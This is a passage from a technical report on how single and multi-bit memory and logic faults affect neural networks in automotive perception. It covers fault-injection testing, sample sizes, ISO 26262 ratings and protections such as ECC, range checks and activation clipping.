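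For the 8-bit versions, the number of biases gives a rough estimate of how much pruning reduces dangerous upsets. Outside the deepest layers, the original network has about 2,400 biases and the pruned network has 730. Upsets in these biases therefore become about a third as frequent after pruning, while upsets overall become a hundredth as frequent. Most of the bits that pruning removed were harmless, so the rate of dangerous upsets falls by much less than the reduction in memory suggests.

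Bits 17 to 31 of these biases make up about 0.014% of the parameter memory in the unpruned network and 0.44% in the pruned one. If no other bits were dangerous, both networks would be within their limits in the failure-rate budget, which are 0.2% and 20% respectively for the full 10 FIT. The true shares are higher because flips in the first layer's weights also cause errors. According to Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, nearly any flip in the pruned network can affect a sensitive parameter.

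Of the versions the group ranks, the unpruned 8-bit network is the most robust to a single bit flip, followed by the pruned 8-bit network, and the pruned 32-bit network is the least robust. A team that has to prune for speed should therefore also quantise, which it would probably do anyway to save memory.

### Folding batch normalisation

The sensitive scale factors can disappear before the network reaches the vehicle. After training, γ, β, μ and v are fixed, so developers can merge batch normalisation into the convolution before it, a step called folding. With w for a weight and b for a bias, the new values are

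new w = γ · w / √v

new b = γ · (b − μ) / √v + β

The folded network computes the same result with fewer parameters. In the 32-bit U-Net, folding removed the layers with the highest error rates. Flips in the deepest layers no longer caused any errors, because those layers had no scale factors left that a flip could turn into NaN. Flips in the convolution weights also did less harm.

The biases became more sensitive because folding made them larger. Before folding, all 64 biases in one decoder layer lay between −1 and 1. Afterwards, 33 had magnitudes between 1 and 2, where a flip of bit 30 produces NaN, and three had magnitudes above 2, where flips in the lower exponent bits can enlarge them. Folding is still worthwhile for robustness. The result about scale factors does not carry over to the 8-bit versions, because they already include folding and so have no separate γ for radiation to hit.

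### Replacing ReLU

ReLU has no upper limit, so it lets a huge positive error through. In their 2025 paper, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues replaced it with functions whose output lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve. The hard sigmoid approximates it with straight lines. For an input x, it equals 0 up to −3, x/6 + 0.5 between −3 and 3, and 1 from 3 upwards.

The table combines the fault tests with measurements on an FPGA board. The error rates are averages over parameter sets and tested bits. Rates for 32-bit and 8-bit networks cover different bits, so they are best compared within a row.

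| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate, original 32-bit | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Mean error rate, pruned 32-bit | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Mean error rate, pruned 8-bit | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| Parameters after pruning (millions) | 0.32 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Global IoU, pruned 8-bit | 94.5% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| IoU for the class "others", pruned 8-bit | 77.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
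| Images per second | 22.7 | 0.59 | 19.8 |
| Energy per image (joules) | 0.29 | 9.73 | 0.35 |

The bounded functions reduce the error rate in every version, but NaN still passes through all three functions. Most of the remaining bit-30 errors come from parameters between 1 and 2, which the flip turns into NaN. The bounded functions also don't protect the last layer, because no activation function follows it. Bit-30 flips in that layer changed 70% of pixels with the sigmoid and 53% with the hard sigmoid, compared with 34% with ReLU. The sigmoid network has only one negative output bias, so five of the six possible bit-30 flips in its output biases make one class win at every pixel.

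The sigmoid is too slow on this board because the accelerator can't compute it, so the general-purpose processor has to. The hard sigmoid is nearly as fast as ReLU, and the group considers it a viable alternative.

The hard sigmoid seems a poor choice for a car. After pruning, its network has 4.6 times as many parameters as the ReLU network and therefore 4.6 times as many upsets, while its mean error rate is about a third of ReLU's. This comparison is rough because the averages weight small and large parameter sets equally, but it suggests that the gain in robustness could vanish. The loss of accuracy affects every image, even on healthy hardware. IoU for the "others" class falls by more than 7 points, and this class must include pedestrians and vehicles because the remaining classes are road, road markings, vegetation and sky.

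The board also stored biases as 8-bit integers, while the simulated networks in the fault tests had 32-bit biases. The high bias bits that caused most of the problems in the simulation do not exist on the board, so the measured error rates may not apply there.

### Transformers

Recent work on flipped bits in transformers has mostly tested image classifiers, and its results are the nearest guide to segmentation transformers such as SegFormer. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) flipped 16,538 bits, one at a time, in a small vision transformer that classifies satellite images. They found that 2.93% of the flips caused a failure, defined as a clear drop in accuracy on 1,000 test images. In 93% of those failures, accuracy collapsed or the calculation produced infinity or NaN.

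Bit 30 is again the main cause of failure. Flipping it led to failure 87% of the time. It is one of 32 bits, so if each is equally likely to flip, it alone accounts for a failure rate of about 2.7%. Flips in the fraction bits caused no failures, even in 4,600 attempts on a larger transformer.

Unlike the U-Net, the transformer has no large region where flips are harmless. Failure rates in its 12 main blocks ranged from 1.8 to 4.3%. Each block adds its result to a common stream of values that runs to the output, so an error at any depth can reach the output directly. At the 20 FIT per megabit assumed for the U-Net, a failure rate of 2.93% would mean about 100 FIT for this small network, ten times the ASIL D limit. The estimate is approximate because the software chose a group of parameters at random and then a number within it, so small groups received more flips than their size warranted.

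Normalisation is a weak point here too. The final LayerNorm, which rescales values much as batch normalisation does, has only 384 parameters, but 11% of flips in it caused a failure. Only about 3% of random flips hit bit 30, so flips in other bits must also cause failures in this layer. Scale factors above 2 would make that possible, as they did in the pruned U-Net, but Bhaduri and colleagues do not report the factors.

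*Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than six random flips sharply reduced the average accuracy of two small transformers. This broadly fits the 2.93% rate, at which six flips would cause a failure in about one run in six. The models were slightly more robust with 16-bit floating-point numbers, but the highest exponent bit, bit 14, was still the most dangerous.

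The choice of transformer also matters. In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025), Swin, which often serves as the encoder in segmentation networks, lost accuracy more abruptly than two other transformers as the number of flips rose. But the experiment left out bit 30 to avoid infinities and NaNs. Because flips in that bit cause most failures, the ranking may not hold for real upsets.

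### More than one bit, and faults outside the parameters

In modern chips, one particle can flip several neighbouring memory cells. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) tested flips of two and three adjacent bits within a number and found that the highest flipped bit determines the damage. Each additional flipped bit reduced the range of harmless low bits by at most one position. Single-flip results are therefore a reasonable guide to multi-bit flips, as long as all the flipped bits belong to the same number.

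Error rates for flipped parameter bits are a poor guide to faults in the arithmetic circuits. A flipped parameter bit gives a filter one wrong weight or bias, whereas a fault during the calculation can corrupt a whole row or block of a feature map. Iurada and colleagues used corruption patterns of this kind, based on physical experiments, and 23% of their faults were critical even though no stored parameter had changed. A vehicle computer is exposed to both kinds of fault, so a low error rate for flipped parameters reflects only part of its risk.

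## What fault-injection tests can prove

A fault-injection test shows how one network responded to certain faults on certain images. A carmaker needs a broader claim, for example that at most one in 5,000 upsets in the network's weights is both dangerous and undetected. That is the limit for the original 8-bit U-Net if its weights get 1 FIT of the failure budget. The claim follows from the test only if four premises hold:

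1. The injected faults resemble the faults that the vehicle's hardware will have.
2. The test includes enough faults to support the claimed rate.
3. The errors that the test counts are the dangerous ones.
4. The vehicle has the same network and the same chip as the test.

### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

Engineers can cause faults at several levels, and the more realistic methods are slower or show less of what happened inside the chip.

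| Method | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software injection | Changes a weight, a feature-map value or the result of an instruction | Cannot reach hidden circuits such as schedulers |
| Register-level simulation | Flips a bit in a model of the chip's registers | Slow, and needs the chip's design |
| Gate-level simulation | Breaks or disturbs a single logic gate in a more detailed model | Slower still |
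| Irradiation | Puts a real chip in a particle beam | Shows the wrong output but not where the fault began |

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected faults into the U-Net in software, which let them make 155,000 bit flips. Low-level simulation of even one matrix multiplication on a GPU can take too long to be practical. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* that one test configuration would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years.

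Researchers put two models of Nvidia GPU in neutron beams. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level, so an hour in the beam equals roughly 110,000 years of natural exposure. They kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs, which made it unlikely that two particles would disturb the same run.

The beam tests included matrix multiplication, which GPUs use to compute convolutions. In most cases, a single neutron corrupted several values in the result, often in part of a row or column, or in a rectangular block. This happens because a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can corrupt the results of all 32 threads.

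Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the beam results in software with YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects. They injected single-bit flips, random values in one thread, random values in a whole warp and zeros in a whole warp. This mixture caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times as many with 16-bit numbers. The share of critical errors was close to that in the beam tests.

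The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software tests used the right mix of fault types. The group injected the same number of each type, while real faults may occur in unequal numbers. It also ran the software tests on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam tests, so those images may be unusually sensitive to faults.

The factor of 8.66 can't simply be applied to the U-Net results because the YOLOv3 test flipped bits in the results of instructions, while the U-Net test flipped bits in stored parameters. A neutron that upsets one memory cell leaves one wrong bit in one weight. The U-Net test models that event well but leaves out faults in the calculation. Iurada and colleagues simulated calculation faults for segmentation, and 19% of them were critical on synthetic street scenes, a slightly smaller share than on real scenes. But they drew the size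 of each error at random and had not yet tested their own network in a beam.

Using software to flip bits in the weights also leaves the rest of the computer running. In the neutron tests, crashes and hangs were more common than wrong results for every network. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong segmentation map, but the vehicle still loses its view of the road.

A silent error can last for dozens of inputs. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports a September 2026 proton test of a small image classifier on an embedded chip that combines processors with an FPGA. In one event, the accelerator gave the same kind of wrong answer for 39 consecutive inputs, naming a class that none of the ten test images contained. The answers arrived at the normal rate, so a timer that checks for late results would not have detected the error. At 30 frames a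 second, 39 frames last 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres.

The proton test used a narrow beam centred on the main chip and a wider beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board. All nine failures began under the wider beam. Nine events are too few to show which parts cause the most failures, but a test that injects faults only into the accelerator could miss a large share of failures.

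### The 2026 GPU study

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (May 2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using over three million simulator hours. In each run, they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, executed one of 63 short test programs, and compared the resulting memory with that of a fault-free run. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, with about 600 million wrong values in total.

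About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers and 1% were infinity or NaN. Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit, so single-bit flips account for less than a fifth of all the wrong values. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports on general-purpose processors, where 72 to 98% of bit-flip errors involved a single bit.

The flips also occurred more often in the low bits of a number, and least often in the exponent bits. In the tests on stored parameters, flips in bit 30, which is part of the exponent, caused most of the damage. A test that flips each bit of a calculated value equally often will therefore produce more huge numbers, and fewer values with several wrong bits, than defects in this GPU would.

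These results undermine any failure rate for a GPU's arithmetic circuits that is based only on single-bit flips. They don't contradict the findings about flipped bits in stored weights, because the study concerns permanent defects in logic and its simulated GPU has error correction for its memory. *TreeFI*, which flips single bits in feature maps as well as weights, states that it measures a defined set of faults and does not evaluate how realistic they are. Its estimates are still correct for that set, but an engineer can't convert them into a failure rate for the chip.

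A single correction factor can't fix the older results, because some of the new fault patterns are less harmful and others are more harmful. A single zero usually does less harm than a huge number. But faults in some of the GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75% of a processor block's output, and a feature map with that much missing could hide an entire street.

The zeros may also be partly a product of the test. Many appeared because a fault stopped the GPU from writing its results, and the output memory had started filled with zeros. A vehicle computer that reuses its memory would keep old values instead, perhaps from the previous frame. A stale feature map could still show a lane as clear after a pedestrian has entered it.

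### How many faults are enough?

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula:

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. When p is unknown, testers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. If N is very large, the formula shortens to

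n ≈ t² · p · (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.025² ≈ 1,537

A margin of error of 2.5 percentage points therefore requires about 1,537 injections, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues made 1,550 in each of their 100 parameter sets. Sampling saves almost no injections when the set is very small. For example, the full formula requires injecting 69 of the 72 possible faults in the last layer's biases.

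The formula is for trials that either fail or don't, while the U-Net test measured the share of pixels that changed label. The sample is still large enough, because a share between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a yes-or-no result with the same average. But the 2.5-point margin applies only to the average over a whole parameter set. Each of the 12 bit positions received about 129 flips per set, so the margin for a single position is up to 8.6 points.

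The margin of error also covers only the choice of faults. If all 1,550 faults are run on the same ten images, the results may not hold for other streets.

### When the test finds no dangerous error

A margin of 2.5 percentage points is far too wide for a failure budget. It is 125 times the limit of one dangerous upset in 5,000, or 0.02%.

Suppose a team flips 1,550 random bits and finds no critical error. The true rate could still be 0.19%, because at that rate a test of this size has a 5% chance of finding nothing:

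(1 − 0.0019)^1,550 ≈ 0.05

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives the highest rate that a test without failures leaves open at 95% confidence. Turned round, it gives the number of trials that each limit in the failure budget requires:

| Network and limit | Largest dangerous share | Random flips needed, with no dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 32-bit, 10 FIT | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
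| Original 8-bit, 10 FIT | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Original 8-bit, 1 FIT | 0.02% | about 15,000 |
| Pruned 8-bit, 1% single-point limit | 1% | about 300 |

The flips have to be spread at random over the whole parameter memory, which the U-Net's 155,000 flips were not.

Running 15,000 flips takes little compute, but a good network can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.01%, half the limit, the test will produce 1.5 dangerous errors on average and has only a 22% chance of producing none. Measuring a rate near 0.02% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 77,000 flips.

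Small samples can also mislead when failure rates are higher. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) compares samples of different sizes, drawn from the 1.9 million possible faults in the configuration memory of an FPGA design. At 99% confidence, a sample of about 16,000 faults with a 1-point margin of error was enough to replace one of 194,000. The results with a 5-point margin were not reliable.

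### Testing by groups, or testing everything

Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of injections. The tester divides the possible faults into groups, tests each group separately and weights its failure rate by that group's share of all faults. In a 32-bit memory, bit 30 is one bit in 32, so 1,550 random flips hit it only about 48 times. A tester could instead flip bit 30 1,000 times. If 300 of those flips were critical, the group would add 30% divided by 32, or 0.94 percentage points, to the overall failure rate.

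*TreeFI* builds such groups automatically for each layer and bit position. It gives each group a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how much the flip changes the stored values, and assigns injections in proportion to

W · √(r · (1 − r))

where W is the group's share of the values. If 90% of the values have a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% have a score of 0.5, the smaller group gets 36% of the injections.

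*TreeFI* works well on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough to test completely. The complete test needed 9.4 million injections into feature maps. *TreeFI* came within 1 percentage point of the complete test's failure rates with 34,934 injections in 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. However, *TreeFI*'s risk score is a guess, and 28 of the 88 settings the developers tried missed the 1-point target somewhere in the network, mostly when the score separated the groups too sharply.

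Stratified sampling can miss rare errors. A large group with no failures in 1,000 trials may still have a failure rate of 0.3%. The tester can do better only by ruling out harm for some groups mathematically, for example by calculating the largest effect that flipping the lowest bit of a weight could have on the class scores.

An exhaustive test, which tries every fault, eliminates sampling error. Such a test is fairly practical for the pruned 8-bit U-Net, whose parameters occupy about 2.5 million bits. Flipping each bit in turn and running ten images per flip takes 25 million runs, or about 13 days on the FPGA board that processes 22.7 images per second, not counting the time to load each fault. The original 8-bit network has 100 times as many bits and would take at least three and a half years on one such board.

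A team with a small network should choose the exhaustive test. It gives an exact rate for single bit flips on the ten test images, and the team can spend its remaining effort on choosing better images. The test provides no information about scenes outside those ten.

### From a flipped bit to a collision

Unlike a count of mislabeled pixels, a closed-loop test can show whether the car would have braked, because the driving software controls a simulated car and each wrong decision changes the camera's next images.

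*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car travelled at 35 mph and started 50 metres behind another vehicle. The team flipped two bits in the network's weights because common memory protection corrects a single flip. Each method had 400 runs, with 20 repeats for every combination of four driving scenarios and five kinds of intended misbehaviour.

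One fault-injection study compared random bit flips with flips that a search program chose because they pushed the predicted path furthest off course. In some runs, the fault appeared at a random moment, and in others it appeared when the car was already close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane.

| Flipped bits | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
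| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Searched | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The bit flips found by search prove that two wrong bits can make this system crash a car within seconds. They don't show how often radiation would cause a crash, because the search looks for the worst of more than 50 billion pairs.

The comparison between random flips and the search is flawed because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, while the search could also choose exponent bits and often did. The random runs therefore never flipped the highest exponent bit, which caused most of the damage in the U-Net. Even for sign bits, 400 runs without a collision do not rule out a collision rate of 0.75%.

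In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software that had separate programs for perception, planning and control. They ran it on an Nvidia Jetson, a real embedded computer, connected to a simulated world on another machine. They injected one, three or five bit flips into the processor's registers while it ran one of these programs, and measured how often the car completed its task. Flips during perception did the least harm and flips during control did the most, because control commands go straight to the steering and brakes.

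That order makes sense for brief faults but may not hold for a corrupted weight. Task completion is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a car that stops safely at the roadside and a car that hits someone have both failed their task.

The driving task changed the outcome too. When the camera lost 10% of its frames, the car completed 94% of its vehicle-following runs but only 55% of its overtaking runs. A team that tests faults only while the car follows another vehicle would greatly underestimate the danger.

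Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such fault tests, which cut the estimated preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. The generated tests ranked the driving tasks in the same order as the manual ones. But with a tenth of the frames missing, overtaking succeeded 62% of the time in the generated tests and 55% in the manual ones, so the generated tests are better suited to finding weak points than to estimating success rates.

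Closed-loop tests come closest to measuring danger. OpenPilot's collision rates do not carry over to a car that steers by a segmentation map, because OpenPilot's network outputs lane lines, other vehicles' positions and a planned path. The obvious next step is to test the worst bit flips for a segmentation network in a closed loop.

### The same fault on a different chip

A network's response to faults depends on its weights and on the chip that runs it. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) showed this for a commercial neural accelerator. The study used register-level simulation to inject more than two million faults for each of three networks, two that classify images and one that recognises speech.

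The Ethos-U55 comes in four sizes, with 32 to 256 units that multiply and add. Changing the number of these units changed the error rates of other circuits too, because the chip divides the work differently. Vulnerability also depended on the network. The circuit that moves data from external memory could be more vulnerable than the activation unit when the chip ran one image classifier and less vulnerable when it ran the other.

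A circuit's area was a poor predictor of its risk. The unit that manages the order of the calculation takes up almost the same area as the activation unit, but it was the most vulnerable part of the chip. If it sends the wrong data to the multipliers, the errors spread, whereas an activation function may hide a small error. Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process cut the rate of silent errors by a factor of 3.3 on average.

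None of the four sizes met the limit that Tyagi and colleagues derived from ASIL D. For the smallest, they allowed one silent error in 10¹⁶ runs of 0.3 milliseconds. That equals 1.2 FIT, or 12% of the 10 FIT budget, in line with the share of a car computer's area that they assign to the accelerator. The paper gives 0.12 FIT, which doesn't match that limit. A carmaker that assigns the accelerator a different share could reach a different conclusion.

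The study assumes that error correction protects the memory, so it injects faults only into the circuits. The U-Net test injects them only into the memory. A team that wants a failure rate for the whole computer needs both kinds of result for its own network and chip. It also has to repeat part of the work after each retraining, because changing the weights changes which bits are dangerous.

### What ISO 26262 asks for

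In Part 4 of its functional-safety standard, ISO (2018) lists fault injection among the tests for combined hardware and software. It serves two purposes there, with different ratings:

| Purpose of the test | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the system meets its technical safety requirements | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
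| Show that safety mechanisms detect hardware faults | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

*Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262*, a presentation from the chip-verification conference DVCon, gives only the second set of ratings and presents it as a general rule. A team that relies on this summary could do too little at ASIL B.

Fault-injection tests are meant to check the safety measures around a function. ISO explains that safety mechanisms are not active in normal operation, so testers have to cause faults to see them work. Most research on neural networks instead measures how much harm a fault does when no safety mechanism intervenes. A carmaker needs that figure for its failure budget, but it still has to test the mechanisms.

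Testing a safety mechanism requires a different sample of faults than estimating what share of faults is dangerous. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) proposes injecting only faults that would make the system fail without a safety mechanism. This tests the mechanism efficiently because it skips harmless faults, but without those faults the results can't show what share of all faults is dangerous.

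ISO prefers tests on the hardware and software intended for production, but allows modified versions where a test technique needs them. Research often falls short of this standard in its choice of hardware. The U-Net campaign, for instance, used a software model whose biases had a different format from those on the group's own FPGA board.

Fault injection can mean different things for a neural network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests randomly altering the weights of a trained network. If the tester changes each weight by a few per cent, the test won't cover the enormous jump in value that a flipped exponent bit can cause.

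In other respects, research goes further than the standard requires. ISO's tables for these tests set no number of injections, and ISO rates fault injection differently at system level because the tests take more effort there. The Ethos-U55 study used millions of faults, and the closed-loop tests followed faults through to a collision. A carmaker can combine the two approaches by running a large automated campaign to find the worst faults, then replaying them on the production computer with every safety mechanism switched on.

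## Error detection and protection inside the network

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. The rate that remains is

fault rate × dangerous share × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Upsets occur in the weights of the original 8-bit U-Net at a rate of about 4,980 FIT. If 1% of these upsets were dangerous, the dangerous rate would be 49.8 FIT, and a protection mechanism would need 98% coverage to reduce it to 1 FIT. A coverage figure applies only to a stated set of faults, so a mechanism that catches 99% of flipped bits in memory may catch none of the faults in a multiplier.

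A mechanism detects an error by reporting that a value is wrong, corrects it by restoring the right value, and masks it by keeping the wrong value from affecting the output. Suppose a flipped bit raises a value in a feature map from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory restores the 0.5. A clipping function replaces the huge number with 0, which is still wrong but usually harmless. A checksum only reports a mismatch, and other software then has to process the frame again, reload the weights or stop the car within the fault-tolerant time interval. Masking needs no such response, but a permanent fault can stay hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous, unless the mechanism also logs the errors it masks.

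### Protecting the hardware

The simplest protection for memory is parity, one extra bit that makes the number of ones in a word even. A single flip makes the number odd, but parity can't show which bit flipped, and it misses two flips in the same word. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores several parity bits for overlapping groups of data bits, so the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which lets it correct any single flip and detect any double flip. Protecting the weights of the original U-Net this way, with each weight stored in 8 bits, takes 31 extra megabits.

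ECC removes most of the danger from single bit flips in stored weights, but it doesn't protect against faulty arithmetic. If a multiplier returns 9 instead of 6, the memory stores the 9 with correct check bits. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* that ECC and parity in a processor's main memories are typically not enough for ASIL B, C or D, because small buffers and logic circuits fail too.

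ECC also turns some silent errors into crashes. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues ran an image classifier on an Nvidia GPU in a neutron beam (*Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, 2025). Switching ECC on cut by 58% the rate of silent errors that left the predicted class unchanged, but roughly tripled the crash rate. With ECC on, about 73% of crashes happened because the memory detected a double bit flip and, by design, raised an exception. In a car, this is worthwhile only if something else can monitor the road during the restart.

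In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. Andreasyan and colleagues report that a RISC-V core with lockstep and ECC, the D45-SE from Andes Technology, received ASIL D certification in 2025. The comparison can detect that the cores disagree but can't identify which one is right. It also misses errors that affect both cores in the same way, such as a corrupted weight read from shared memory. Lockstep roughly doubles the circuit area, which adds little to a small control processor but a lot to an accelerator with thousands of multipliers.

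A self-test feeds known patterns through a circuit and compares the results with stored answers. It finds permanent faults but misses transient ones, which are gone by the time it runs. The circuit can't process images during the test, so a designer may run the longer tests only when the car starts. A multiplier that breaks ten minutes into a trip could then corrupt every frame until the next start.

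Duplication means running the whole network twice and comparing the outputs, which doubles the computation. A second run on the same chip catches most transient calculation errors, but it misses errors caused by a corrupted weight or a broken multiplier because both runs repeat them. Triple modular redundancy adds a third copy and takes a majority vote. According to *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), this adds more than twice the original resources.

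Whether duplication is practical depends on the network, though researchers often dismiss it as too computationally demanding. Autoware's lighter SceneSeg network is fast enough to process every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera twice, while the original version is too slow to process every frame even once.

### A range check for convolutions

ISO 26262 lists range checks among its error-detection methods for software, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* considers them equally usable with machine learning. In 2017, engineers at Intel and the chip maker NXP designed a range check for a small network that labels each pixel as road or not road. The network has about 100,000 parameters and reached an intersection over union (IoU) of around 93% on half-size Cityscapes images. The engineers assumed that parity or error-correcting codes (ECC) would protect the memory,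 and looked for a way to check the arithmetic with little extra hardware. Their check avoids multiplications because a multiplier is more than 20 times the size of an adder.

One output value of a convolution is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The engineers choose a reference input s, which they call a seed, and calculate f(s) in advance. Subtracting the two results removes the bias:

f(x) − f(s) = w₁(x₁ − s₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − sₙ)

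By the triangle inequality, the magnitude of a sum is never larger than the sum of the magnitudes of its terms. If Q is the magnitude of the largest weight, it follows that

|f(x) − f(s)| ≤ Q · (|x₁ − s₁| + … + |xₙ − sₙ|)

A result outside this limit must be wrong. For example, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1, the seed (0.5, 0.5) gives a result of 0.25. The input (0.8, 0.4) differs from the seed by a total of 0.4. Multiplying this by the larger weight, 0.5, gives a limit of 0.2, so the result must lie between 0.05 and 0.45. The correct result, 0.42, passes. The check catches a fault that changes it to 1,000 but misses one that changes it to 0.10.

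The limit gets looser as a filter gets larger. The first layer's filters have 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 inputs. If each input differs from the seed by 0.25 and Q is 0.5, the check accepts any result within 9.4 of the seed's. To keep the differences small, the engineers place the seed near the middle of the inputs' range or at their average.

Coverage here means the share of all representable numbers that the check would reject as errors. Over about 1.6 billion samples from the first layer, coverage averaged 45% in floating point with a mid-range seed, 47% in floating point with an average seed, and 97% in fixed point, where representable numbers are evenly spaced. The lowest coverage observed in fixed point was around 77%.

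Floating point scores badly because its numbers are concentrated near zero. Even a check that missed only errors between −0.5 and 0.5 would score just 51%. Many of the errors it missed would be as small as 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to affect a segmentation map.

This calculation counts the possible values that the check rejects, whereas diagnostic coverage depends on how often dangerous errors occur. The fixed-point results range from −128 to 128, so a check that rejects 97% of values still lets errors pass in a gap about 7.7 wide. If that gap runs from −3.8 to 3.8, the check would catch only 19% of single-bit flips, because each flip changes the result by a power of two and only the top six of the 32 bits change it by 4 or more.

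Missing small errors would be acceptable if they were harmless, so the engineers tested this by injecting more than 500 million errors, one at a time, into the feature maps of the floating-point network. One series used errors that the check would miss, and another used errors between −0.5 and 0.5. Errors in the first layers did less damage on average than those in later layers, but they caused some of the largest changes.

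Even in the series with errors no larger than 0.5, some errors changed more than 3% of the output pixels. At half the Cityscapes resolution, 3% is nearly 16,000 pixels, or the area of about 15 pedestrians at 38 metres. The engineers had treated a loss of 1 to 2% as tolerable and concede that the larger changes need careful assessment. Half a billion injections also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible errors. The engineers estimate that testing 1% of the possible small errors in the first layer would take over 22 trillion injections for a single image.

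### Clipping activations

Clipping compares each activation with a limit fixed before the car drives. The simplest version, ReLU6, works like ReLU but replaces any value above 6 with 6. Iurada and colleagues compared ReLU6 with two methods that adapt to the network.

The statistical check, by Burel, Evans and Anghel, records the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each layer's activations after training. It assumes a fault when both the average and the minimum fall outside their usual ranges, and it sets the faulty values to zero. Iurada and colleagues' own method, ReLUMax, stores one number per activation function, the largest value the function produces during training. In use, it replaces anything larger with zero. Iurada and colleagues report that this adds no delay.

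They tested all the methods on DeepLabV3 with the stripe and block faults described earlier. All figures are percentages. GTA5 is a set of synthetic street scenes.

| Protection | Cityscapes mIoU, no faults | Cityscapes mIoU, faults | Critical errors, Cityscapes | Critical errors, GTA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.62 | 51.59 | 23.06 | 19.20 |
| Training with faults | 72.30 | 56.14 | 22.97 | 14.43 |
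| ReLU6 | 71.73 | 55.12 | 23.10 | 12.16 |
| ReLU6 and training with faults | 72.14 | 58.36 | 21.85 | 10.90 |
| Statistical check | 72.47 | 67.97 | 17.33 | 7.61 |
| ReLUMax | 72.53 | 70.07 | 13.00 | 5.26 |

ReLUMax recovers most of the lost mIoU and has almost no downside on healthy hardware. It clearly outperforms no protection, but its advantage over the statistical check on Cityscapes is less certain because both critical-error figures have a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. ReLU6 raised mIoU on images of real streets but did not reduce critical errors, so it would have looked useful if judged by mIoU alone.

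Iurada and colleagues also show the image that faults degraded most when the network had no protection. The statistical check and ReLU6 combined with fault training both removed every person from the segmentation map, while ReLUMax kept the people in the right places. This is only one image, but it shows that suppressing a fault can also remove pedestrians from the output.

The 13% is the share of deliberately injected faults that caused a critical error, not a failure rate over time. To get a failure rate, an engineer would have to multiply it by the rate at which such faults occur on the vehicle's chip. If that rate were 50 FIT, critical errors would fall from 11.5 FIT to 6.5 FIT, just inside the entire ASIL D budget. If it were 500 FIT, both networks would far exceed the budget.

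ReLUMax prevents about 44% of the critical errors on Cityscapes and 73% on GTA5, which is modest diagnostic coverage. A circuit with these faults would need another mechanism to meet the 1% limit on single-point faults at ASIL D.

### A safety argument for range restriction

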